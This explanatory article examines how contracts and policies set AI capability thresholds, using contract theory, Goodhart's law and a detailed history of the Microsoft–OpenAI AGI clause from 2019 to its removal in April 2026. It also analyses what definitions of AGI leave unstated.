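# How contracts, laws and safety policies define advanced AI: technical tests, expert judgement and financial triggers

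## What a capability trigger is and what it must do

A capability trigger is a condition in a contract, law or company policy that takes effect when an AI system, or the company behind it, crosses a stated threshold. It may end a licence, start a duty to report to a regulator, or require a developer to add stronger safeguards before releasing a model. From 2019 to April 2026, for instance, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legislators have set similar thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and AI companies have based theirs on specific dangerous skills, such as helping to build weapons.

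People who draft a trigger have a target capability in mind, often the ability to do most of the work that humans do. They can seldom measure it directly, so they specify a proxy, such as a test score, a sum of money or a panel's ruling. Most problems with triggers come from differences between the proxy and the target capability.

### A licence that ends at AGI

Suppose a maker of hospital software signs a ten-year licence with a supplier of AI models. The customer pays $50 million a year for access to every model the supplier builds, and the contract has one sentence on termination: "This licence ends when the supplier achieves AGI." In the fourth year, the supplier builds a system that beats a well-educated adult in most written examinations and writes working programs, but loses track of any project that lasts longer than a few days. The supplier writes to the customer that the licence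 has ended, and the customer disputes this.

Both may be honest and agree on every fact about the system, yet still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the term has no agreed definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that grade systems by depth and breadth of ability, those that compare them with the profile of human mental abilities, and those that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. A sixth, deflationary position gives no yes-or-no verdict. Aguilera Briones chose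 the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is a worked example rather than a measurement of where AI stands. Better systems would change some of the verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

The other words in the sentence are about as ambiguous. It is unclear whether the supplier has "achieved" AGI if the system exists only in its laboratory, succeeds one time in three, or costs more to run than the staff it would replace. It is also unclear whether the achievement is the supplier's if another firm built half of the system, and whether the customer loses the older models already running in its hospital software when the licence "ends".

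### The five parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has five parts, and the one-sentence licence contains barely one. The fuller version in the table is also an invented example and is not a recommendation.

| Part | What it settles | One-sentence licence | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | What someone measures or rules on | Only the word "AGI" | Share of 500 listed office tasks that the system completes unaided |
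| Threshold | How much is enough | Missing | 90 per cent |
| Decider | Whose finding counts | Missing, so a court | A testing firm that both parties pay |
| Consequence | What changes, and when | The licence "ends" | Access to new models stops after 180 days; the customer keeps the old ones |
| Rule for disputes and revision | How a party contests a finding, and how the line can change | Missing, so a lawsuit or a new bargain | One retest, then arbitration; a review of the task list every second year |

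Scott and Triantis's *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) reduces contract terms to a similar form, in which one party must pay Y when X occurs. The parties can define X at three levels of precision, as a single piece of evidence, such as a signed document; a specific event, such as the delivery of a widget of a certain weight; or a vague standard, such as the delivery of a widget in "merchantable" condition. In the licence, these would be a certificate from a named testing firm, a score of 90 per cent on the task list, and the term "AGI" with no definition. A vague term still needs a proxy, but a judge chooses it years later instead of the parties choosing it at signing.

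### What the parties can see and what a court can check

Economists have a general explanation for why sensible people sign contracts with vague terms. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each side owes in every possible future. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, write that the parties fail to imagine some events, cannot clearly describe others or prove them to an enforcer, and want to save on the cost of drafting and enforcement. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party fill it in.

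Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the formal theory of such incomplete contracts from 1983 onwards. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), explains it using the example of a power plant that settles next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and the contract cannot list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to dig but more to burn, and the mine may be entitled to deliver it. The outcome then depends on who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out, which Hart and Grossman called the residual control right. AGI in the licence is like the pure coal in this example, because both parties know at signing that they will care about it but neither can yet specify it.

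The theory distinguishes observable facts, which the parties can see, from verifiable facts, which they can also prove to a court. After a year with a new system, the customer's and supplier's engineers may both know quite well whether it could run a hospital's billing department, but a judge has only the conflicting testimony of each side's paid experts. In AI, a capability may not even be observable to both parties, since a supplier has unreleased systems that its customer never uses. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, separate the problem that each party knows things the other does not from the problem that the court knows less than either. Scott and Triantis call a fact nonverifiable when the cost of proving it at trial outweighs the benefit of the clause.

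So parties often contract on something easier to prove than what they want. A manufacturer who wants a distributor to do good work may contract on sales volume. Venture capital contracts are more like a capability trigger. Hart reports a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of start-up deals in which the investor can gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, even if nobody has broken a promise. But earnings closely reflect what an investor cares about, and no number that is as easy to prove reflects general intelligence as closely.

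Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that a contract can make the parties reveal what a court cannot see. Suppose the mine's true cost is $60 a ton, but its manager claims $80 in the hope of a better price. The plant may challenge her and name $60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to supply coal at $70. If she accepts, she has shown that her claim was false, and the plant collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of the same size. Foreseeing this, she tells the truth. A hospital-software company could try the same on its supplier by offering it the work of a thousand clerks at a price that only a machine could meet. The result would reveal more about the cost of clerical work than about intelligence. Hart replied that eighteen years after their paper he knew of no contract that used such a device, and he concluded that real parties are not as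 rational as the theory requires.

Choi and Triantis offer another defence of vague terms. Buyers of companies commonly reserve the right to walk away after a "material adverse change" in the target's business, and drafters have kept that phrase vague despite years of advice to replace it with figures for revenue or share price. Such figures are easy to draft and cheap to prove, but they are noisy measures of whether the business has changed in the relevant way. Suing over a vague term is expensive, which deters parties that doubt their own case. On this view, the supplier might do well to leave "AGI" vague.

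The argument holds only if the court's judgement is correlated with the truth, and the licence looks weak on that point. Scott and Triantis describe a 1978 case in which a judge had to decide whether the brewer Falstaff had used its "best efforts" to sell a beer. He compared its sales with those of two similar brewers. A judge who has to decide whether AGI has been achieved has no similar cases to compare. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that negotiators withhold information and weigh their own costs, whereas the theory assumes that they weigh joint costs. Vague wording may also survive because each side expects to win a later dispute over it.

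### False triggers and missed triggers

A proxy can produce a false trigger, where the condition is met although the capability is absent, or a missed trigger, where the capability is present but the condition is not met.

Suppose the customer pays $50 million a year under the licence for models that are worth $80 million a year to it. A false trigger at the end of the fourth year would cost the customer $30 million a year for the remaining six years, or $180 million in total, unless it found another supplier. The supplier would be free to sell the same models again at a higher price. If real AGI would be worth $500 million a year to this customer and the trigger missed it, the supplier would have to provide it for $50 million a year, forgoing up to $450 million a year. The customer therefore wants a trigger that rarely fires, while the supplier wants one that fires easily, and each can defend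 its preference as a concern for accuracy.

Raising the threshold from 90 to 98 per cent of the tasks makes false triggers rarer but missed triggers more common. This shifts the expected loss from the customer to the supplier without resolving their dispute. Only a better proxy can reduce both kinds of error at once.

When the consequence is a safety duty, a false trigger burdens the developer with unnecessary precautions, while a missed trigger endangers the public, who are not party to any agreement. Aguilera Briones concludes that a rule meant to prompt early protection can reasonably tolerate false positives that a rule for settling rights cannot. A definition that works well in a safety policy may therefore work poorly in a licence.

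### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) repeats the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording conflates two failures that a drafter should distinguish.

A proxy may be loosely tied to its target from the start, before anyone has a reason to cheat. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which follows a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the relation in one line:

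M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If a system scores 20 points above average, the best estimate of its real capability is only 10 points above average, because on average half of the excess comes from luck or quirks of the test. A drafter who knows the spreads can correct for this by setting the threshold higher.

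The correction depends on extreme errors being rare enough. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme capability (technically, if ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of G), the same paper finds that measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top values of M. The very highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors. This matters for triggers because they depend only on the top of the range. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and found that this did not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. For cases where only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, they give an example in which pushing the measure too far still backfires.

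In these models nobody influences the discrepancy ξ, but a party with $450 million a year at stake can try to change it. The supplier could train its system on tasks that resemble the 500 on the list, or hire people to tune it for each one. The score would then rise while the capability stayed roughly the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as adversaries gaming the chosen proxy. Even plentiful past data offer little help, because they come from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate the score. Conversely, a developer that would have to provide expensive safeguards above a threshold has reason to keep its measured score below it.

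A drafter can fix a proxy that tracks capability poorly by choosing a better measure or correcting the threshold. If the proxy becomes less accurate when people have a reason to manipulate it, the drafter has to have someone who doesn't gain from the result do the measuring, or make the score hard to fake.

### Four questions for any trigger

The same four questions apply whether the proxy is a definition, a score, a panel's ruling, a sum of money or an amount of computation.

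1. Does it track the capability? The test is how often false and missed triggers would occur if everybody behaved honestly. The annual revenue of the licence's supplier, for example, could pass any figure on the strength of a good sales force.

2. Can an outsider check it? Revenue does well here, because auditors examine it anyway. The word "AGI" may describe what the parties care about better than any number could, and it does badly.

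3. Who can move it? This covers the party that can push the proxy up or down, and also the party that appoints the decider or may rewrite the rule. Aguilera Briones would have an audit record who wrote a definition, who gains from its verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it, without treating an interest as proof of bad faith. In the licence, control over the trigger would give the supplier the same hold that the coal mine has over the power plant. Once the customer has rebuilt its products around the models, the supplier can threaten to declare AGI and ask for a higher fee. A customer who foresees this will build less on them.

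4. How fast does it go stale? A task list that defeats every system at signing may be routine for a cheap one three years later, and growth in the market can carry revenue past a fixed sum with no change in what the systems can do. Scott and Triantis expect parties to write precise terms where the proxy will stay accurate whatever happens, and to leave the choice to a later decider where it may not. AI falls mostly in the latter group, which is why the rule for revision matters so much. Aguilera Briones asks that any revision apply only to future results: a line that someone can move after seeing the score has stopped being a threshold.

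## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI worked much like the one in the hospital licence. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab, and by 2017 its founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. Microsoft supplied money and the use of its cloud computing service, Azure, to train large models. In return, OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft, except for any system that counted as AGI. The two companies rewrote the terms in 2023 and 2025 and dropped the clause in 2026, without OpenAI ever having declared AGI.

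The evidence for these terms is uneven. The companies published outlines of the 2019, 2025 and 2026 deals. The 36-page contract of 2019 became public in the spring of 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. In that case Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its non-profit mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). For the second test of 2023 and the quarrel of 2025, the evidence is mostly press reports based on unnamed sources or on documents OpenAI gave to investors.

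| Terms agreed | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would then lose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI and to later systems | Company statements, contract exhibit, press reports |
| January 2023 | OpenAI's board, with a profit test whose method Microsoft had to approve | Disputed: access, exclusivity or both | Press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusivity, research methods and revenue share | Company statement |
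| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Company statement, as outsiders read it |

### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership on 22 July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, the co-founder who wrote the announcement, explained that OpenAI had to pay for computing, and that building its own product would have meant changing its focus.

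Brockman described an AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter. A system that knew more medicine, law and physics than any human but needed constant supervision would fit Brockman's description but not the contract's.

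OpenAI's non-profit board was responsible for applying that definition. According to OpenAI's 2023 public description of its structure, the board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, and any such system was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported during later negotiations that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless the board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so OpenAI both knew more than its partner about its unreleased systems and had the right to decide whether they were AGI.

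At first, Microsoft had little to lose if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The court in *Musk v. Altman* described the financial terms in its January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in return for rights to OpenAI's profits up to $20 billion. A separate joint development agreement gave it an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year. If the board had declared AGI in 2020, Microsoft would have lost its claim on future systems, but it did not yet have a large business built on existing ones.

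Reports differ on how Microsoft's executives saw the clause when they signed it. The Information wrote that they had few reservations, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which sources said that some executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse.

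Both accounts may be true of different people, and internal emails support parts of each. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, found an email from around the start of 2018 in which Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no immediate breakthrough in AGI. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far ahead Google was in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the real money to come from Azure revenue rather than the investment itself. A company that wanted to sell computing power, feared Google and did not expect AGI soon could accept the clause because it seemed to be giving up little.

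For OpenAI, the clause served its mission. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, it was meant to prevent a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

Microsoft also gained a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure that year. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court documents, lists such changes among the "Major Decisions" that required approval by a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. The veto was unrelated to AGI, but six years later it gave Microsoft the means to renegotiate the clause.

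### 2021 and 2023: higher stakes and a second test

The clause became a bigger risk to Microsoft as its licence grew. In March 2021, Microsoft invested $2 billion more, with returns capped at $12 billion. In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with returns capped at $60 billion and the cap rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. The court's order shows that each round also widened Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft used those rights to build Copilot, its line of AI assistants, so an AGI declaration by OpenAI's board would have disrupted products Microsoft was already selling.

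The 2023 deal also added a test called "Sufficient AGI", which concerned the profit that OpenAI's systems could generate. Outsiders know about it mainly from reports in The Information, which can be read in two ways.

On one reading, any claim to AGI had to meet the profit test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the report, the documents said AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. On this reading, even if OpenAI's board sincerely believed it had built AGI, it would have had to show this earning power before Microsoft lost anything.

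On the other reading, the clause had two triggers with different consequences. According to a 2025 report relayed by The Decoder and Landymore, a board finding of AGI under the 2019 definition still cut off Microsoft's access to later technology. A finding of Sufficient AGI ended only Microsoft's exclusive rights, which would have let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. In this version, the systems only had to be capable of earning $92 billion for Microsoft alone, which is also the sum of the three return limits in the court's order. OpenAI's board made the finding, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

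The difference would have mattered in a dispute. Suppose the board had declared in 2025 that a new coding system was AGI. If the profit test was a condition of every claim, OpenAI would also have had to show that the system could earn about $100 billion. If the two triggers were separate, the board's declaration alone would have ended Microsoft's access to later models, and the profit test would have affected only exclusivity.

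The companies' behaviour in 2025 fits separate triggers better. Microsoft fought hard to remove the clause, and it would have had less reason to do so if AGI could be declared only after a calculation whose method it had approved. This isn't conclusive, because the parties could still have spent years arguing over the method, and documents written for investors are in principle better evidence than the recollections of unnamed people. The earlier report may have merged two contractual terms into one. The trial exhibit cannot settle the question because it predates the second test by more than three years.

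The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. OpenAI indirectly confirmed some such restriction in October 2025, when it announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with others. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2027, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's new models three years before it was allowed to build an equivalent, assuming the restriction remained in force after the declaration.

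### The dispute of 2025

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn. It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, an executive in Microsoft's corporate development team, later testified that Microsoft could veto this change. GeekWire reports that a financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Landymore put the funding at risk at $20 billion.

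Each company could now seriously harm the other. OpenAI's board could declare AGI and end Microsoft's access to new models, while Microsoft could withhold its consent and deprive OpenAI of its financing. Unlike the coal mine and the power plant in Hart's example, Microsoft and OpenAI each held a residual control right, over different matters, and they could trade.

Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its own rights past 2030, according to The Decoder's summary of the reporting. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20 per cent of its revenue. The negotiators discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This would have helped Microsoft by raising the threshold, but it would not have made the threshold easier to measure.

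The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI would soon be able to declare it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said on a podcast in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself, and he proposed growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy as the real test. Both views may have been sincere, but each suited the man's company under the contract, so neither man was well placed to decide the question. Nadella's test would have kept the licence in force well after a system could do most human work, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

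According to Landymore's account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI's executives considered releasing a coding agent (a system that writes and runs software on its own) that was better than an advanced human programmer, and declaring AGI on that basis. This was a discussion among executives, not a decision by the board, but it illustrates how much room the 2019 definition left for interpretation. Programming is only one occupation, and the definition referred to most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have replied that a system able to write any program could soon automate many other jobs.

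Microsoft could have sued if it thought OpenAI had declared AGI in bad faith, and some of its executives believed the clause was unenforceable. It still had reason to negotiate over the clause rather than ask for something else, because the clause could hurt it long before a court ruled. During a lawsuit, Microsoft would have been selling Copilot without knowing whether it could use the next generation of models. Its executives may also have been wrong about the law, and a mistake would have been very expensive.

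Microsoft also lacked a clear view of the facts it would have needed in court. It had hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI company Inflection, to depend less on OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations. OpenAI reportedly shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. These complaints come from one side and from unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, Microsoft could not easily have proved to a judge that an unreleased system fell short of AGI.

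OpenAI had reasons not to declare AGI. A declaration would have risked a long lawsuit while the company was trying to raise money, and Microsoft could have responded by refusing to approve the conversion. Landymore reports that OpenAI considered an antitrust suit instead. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September 2025, gave themselves 45 days to agree the details, and closed the deal on 28 October.

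### October 2025: what the panel's verdict would have changed

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft supported the conversion and afterwards held a stake worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of the new company. OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. Under the published wording, the panel could reject OpenAI's claim but could not start the verification process itself.

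The table shows what would have happened to Microsoft's rights in each case. An API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model.

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified no AGI | If the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, including later models, with safety guardrails |
| Exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API | Continues | Ends |
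| Access to research methods | Through 2030 | Ends |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues, with payments over a longer period | Ends |
| Freedom to build AGI itself | Yes | Yes |

The largest change is in the first row. Under the original clause, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's new systems just when they became most valuable. Under the revised terms, it would keep access until 2032 whatever the panel decided. If AGI were declared by mistake, Microsoft would lose exclusivity, research methods and revenue, but not the models behind its products. The change in the last row allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but limited the computing power for models it built with OpenAI's intellectual property before any declaration.

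OpenAI described research methods as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, and gave as an example models intended only for research or internal use. So if OpenAI had built an AGI and kept it for internal use, Microsoft might have lost its claim to that system once the panel verified it. But OpenAI also said Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and model architecture. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and lawyers could have argued over them if an internal system had ever reached the panel.

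A failure by the panel to recognise AGI would now affect the revenue share most. Research access would end by 2030 at the latest, but OpenAI announced no end date for the payments other than the panel's verdict. If OpenAI built a system that could do most human work and the panel did not agree that it was AGI, OpenAI would keep paying. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to seek an early verdict and Microsoft a financial reason to hope for a late one.

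The package also included terms unrelated to AGI. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Six days after the closing, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure's rival. OpenAI could also now develop some products with other companies, release certain models with open weights, and serve US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft's rights excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. Because the companies agreed to all these terms at once, outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft gave up in exchange for the weaker AGI clause.

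### From "unchanged" in February to gone in April

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said this did not change the terms between them (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and their revenue share was unchanged. Azure remained the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" API, which keeps no memory of earlier requests, even for requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. The companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved also remained the same.

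Microsoft and OpenAI said in their statement that the clause was still in the contract, but they did not repeat the definition of AGI. The 2019 contract was not yet public, so outsiders, including investors and customers whose plans depended on the clause, could not tell whether the companies were confirming the original wording, the profit test of 2023 or some combination of the two.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. Willison quotes the main terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. Until then it had paid 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure,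 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider, although its products will still launch first on Azure.

Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, "as far as I can tell", and The Decoder also reported this. The new terms support their reading. Microsoft's exclusivity would have ended with AGI, but the amendment has already ended it. The revenue share no longer depends on a panel, because it has a fixed end date. Neither Willison nor The Decoder reports what happened to the rights to research methods, but under the October terms these would have expired in 2030 at the latest.

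OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by proving that it has built AGI, and it no longer receives payments from Microsoft. In exchange, what it owes is capped and it is free to sell elsewhere. Microsoft loses the exclusivity it had held in some form since 2019, but is assured that no declaration of AGI will interrupt its licence or its income from OpenAI before the stated dates.

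### Possible reasons for dropping the clause

The companies did not explain why they gave up the clause. They said the new agreement brought more clarity, flexibility and predictability. Removing an undefined event from the contract could have those effects, but so could many other changes. Any fuller explanation is an inference from the terms and press reports.

The best-supported explanation is a dispute over Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The Information reported, according to The Decoder, that the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to offer AI products on AWS, which Microsoft feared might breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks. If this is right, OpenAI wanted to be free of Azure's exclusivity immediately and could not wait for a panel to verify AGI. Once Microsoft agreed to give up exclusivity, that issue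 no longer depended on the AGI clause. On this account, the clause lost much of its use because the companies settled a dispute about cloud services, not because they set out to solve the problem of defining AGI.

That would still have left the revenue share, for which a fixed end date had advantages for both sides. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year. Under the October terms, a verdict at the end of 2027 that OpenAI had reached AGI would have saved it $30 billion by the end of 2030. Both companies would have had reason to spend heavily on experts and lawyers, and neither could have planned on the money. An end date and a cap remove most of this uncertainty, and an accountant can check both.

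Microsoft's stake may also have made a compromise easier. Because Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, it indirectly bears about 27 cents of every dollar OpenAI pays it, ignoring taxes and later dilution. It therefore has less to gain from fighting over payments than an outside licensee would. The Decoder expects Microsoft to profit mainly as a shareholder from now on.

The clause was originally meant to keep AGI away from a single profit-driven company, but OpenAI had already given up that protection. The October agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI, and the non-profit whose board could once withhold them had become a minority shareholder. After that, a finding of AGI would mainly have changed how much money each company received and where OpenAI could sell its products, and they could settle those questions without deciding what AGI was.

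## Definitions in words

OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles behind the definition in the 2019 contract, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

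The charter's phrase is fairly precise for a definition of AGI, because it specifies both a comparison group (humans) and a quantity to measure (a share of work). The wording in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", specifies only the comparison group. Aguilera Briones notes that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A tester would have to settle more than three to apply the charter's phrase.

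### What each term leaves open

"Humans" could mean the average adult, the average person in a given job, or the best person in that job. A system that translates better than 99 per cent of adults may still be worse than nearly every professional translator, because few adults translate at all. For a licence, professionals are the sensible comparison, since the customer would otherwise hire one. It still matters a good deal whether the system has to beat the median professional or the top one.

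"Economically valuable work" can include physical work. A system without a body cannot lay bricks or turn a patient in bed, so a definition that includes such jobs sets a much higher bar than one limited to office work. Unpaid work is another difficulty, because any measure of value based on payroll data will leave out valuable work such as looking after one's own children.

It also matters whether a definition refers to tasks or whole jobs. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116. The two events sound almost the same, yet the estimates are 69 years apart. Part of that gap may reflect real obstacles between doing tasks and replacing workers, but part probably comes from the wording of the questions.

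The charter's word "outperform" doesn't account for cost. A system that writes slightly better reports than an accountant for ten times the fee outperforms the accountant on quality, but nobody would buy it. The survey question avoids this problem by including the words "more cheaply". Even a system that is both better and cheaper need not take over the work. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave the rest to people, who have what economists call a comparative advantage in that work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of this human advantage. The charter's phrase covers only AI capability.

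"Highly autonomous" covers a wide range. One system may need a page of exact instructions and a person to check the result, while another works out for itself what the client wants. The law can also limit a system's autonomy, however good the system is. For example, a diagnostic system can't work alone if a doctor has to sign every diagnosis.

Finally, the phrase leaves open which year's jobs count. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recall that the electronic calculator took over the job of human calculators, who then retrained for work it could not do. Modern farm machines outperform humans at most of the work people did when most of them farmed by hand, although hardly anyone would call the machines highly autonomous. If the measure is instead the jobs people hold at the time, the threshold rises as people move into work that machines cannot yet do. Mazeika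 and colleagues expect AI to differ from the calculator, because a system able to do all current remote work, without having merely been fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn the new jobs too. If they are right, the choice of year matters less as a system approaches full generality, and matters most for systems in the middle of the range, where the word "most" sets the threshold.

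### Passing by count and failing by pay

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work, meaning more than half, can depend on whether work is measured by number of tasks or by wages. Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of task and an annual wage bill of $100 billion. A new system outperforms people at 600 of the tasks, which account for $30 billion in wages. The other 400 pay, on average, three and a half times as much per task. The system is therefore AGI if "most" refers to the number of tasks, where its share is 60 per cent, but not if it refers to wages, where its share is 30 per cent.

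Such gaps turn up in real tests. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI systems freelance projects for which clients would have paid a total of $143,991. The best system, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed equal shares of the projects, yet Sonnet's were worth about 50 per cent more than Grok's.

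If the price of the work that the system has taken over falls by nine-tenths and buyers order the same amount as before, spending on the 600 tasks drops from $30 billion to $3 billion, while the other 400 still cost $70 billion. The system's share of all spending falls from 30 per cent to 4 per cent, although it can do everything it could do before. If it then improves until it covers tasks that used to cost $60 billion, it passes at the old prices. At the new prices it fails by a wide margin, because those tasks cost $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13 per cent.

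In general, let s be the share of the old wage bill that the system's tasks made up, and k the spending on those tasks now as a fraction of what it was. The system's share of current spending is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

which exceeds one half only when s is greater than 1 / (1 + k). With k at one-tenth, the system would have to outperform people at 91 per cent of the work, by the old prices, before it reached half by the new ones. A clause that refers to current spending therefore tends to miss its target precisely because the system has succeeded.

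Demand may soften this, since spending on the cheap work stays at $30 billion if buyers order ten times as much of it. Figures from Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, are mixed. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent on the year, while average income per contract fell by 13 per cent, so total income in that category grew by about 65 per cent. But postings for writing fell by 32 per cent and those for translation by 20 per cent, according to a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. The figures show that the weights can change a great deal within a year, but not what the systems could do alone, because all these jobs were for human freelancers, many of whom use AI themselves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study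 with Upwork, found that clients are also bundling skills in new ways.

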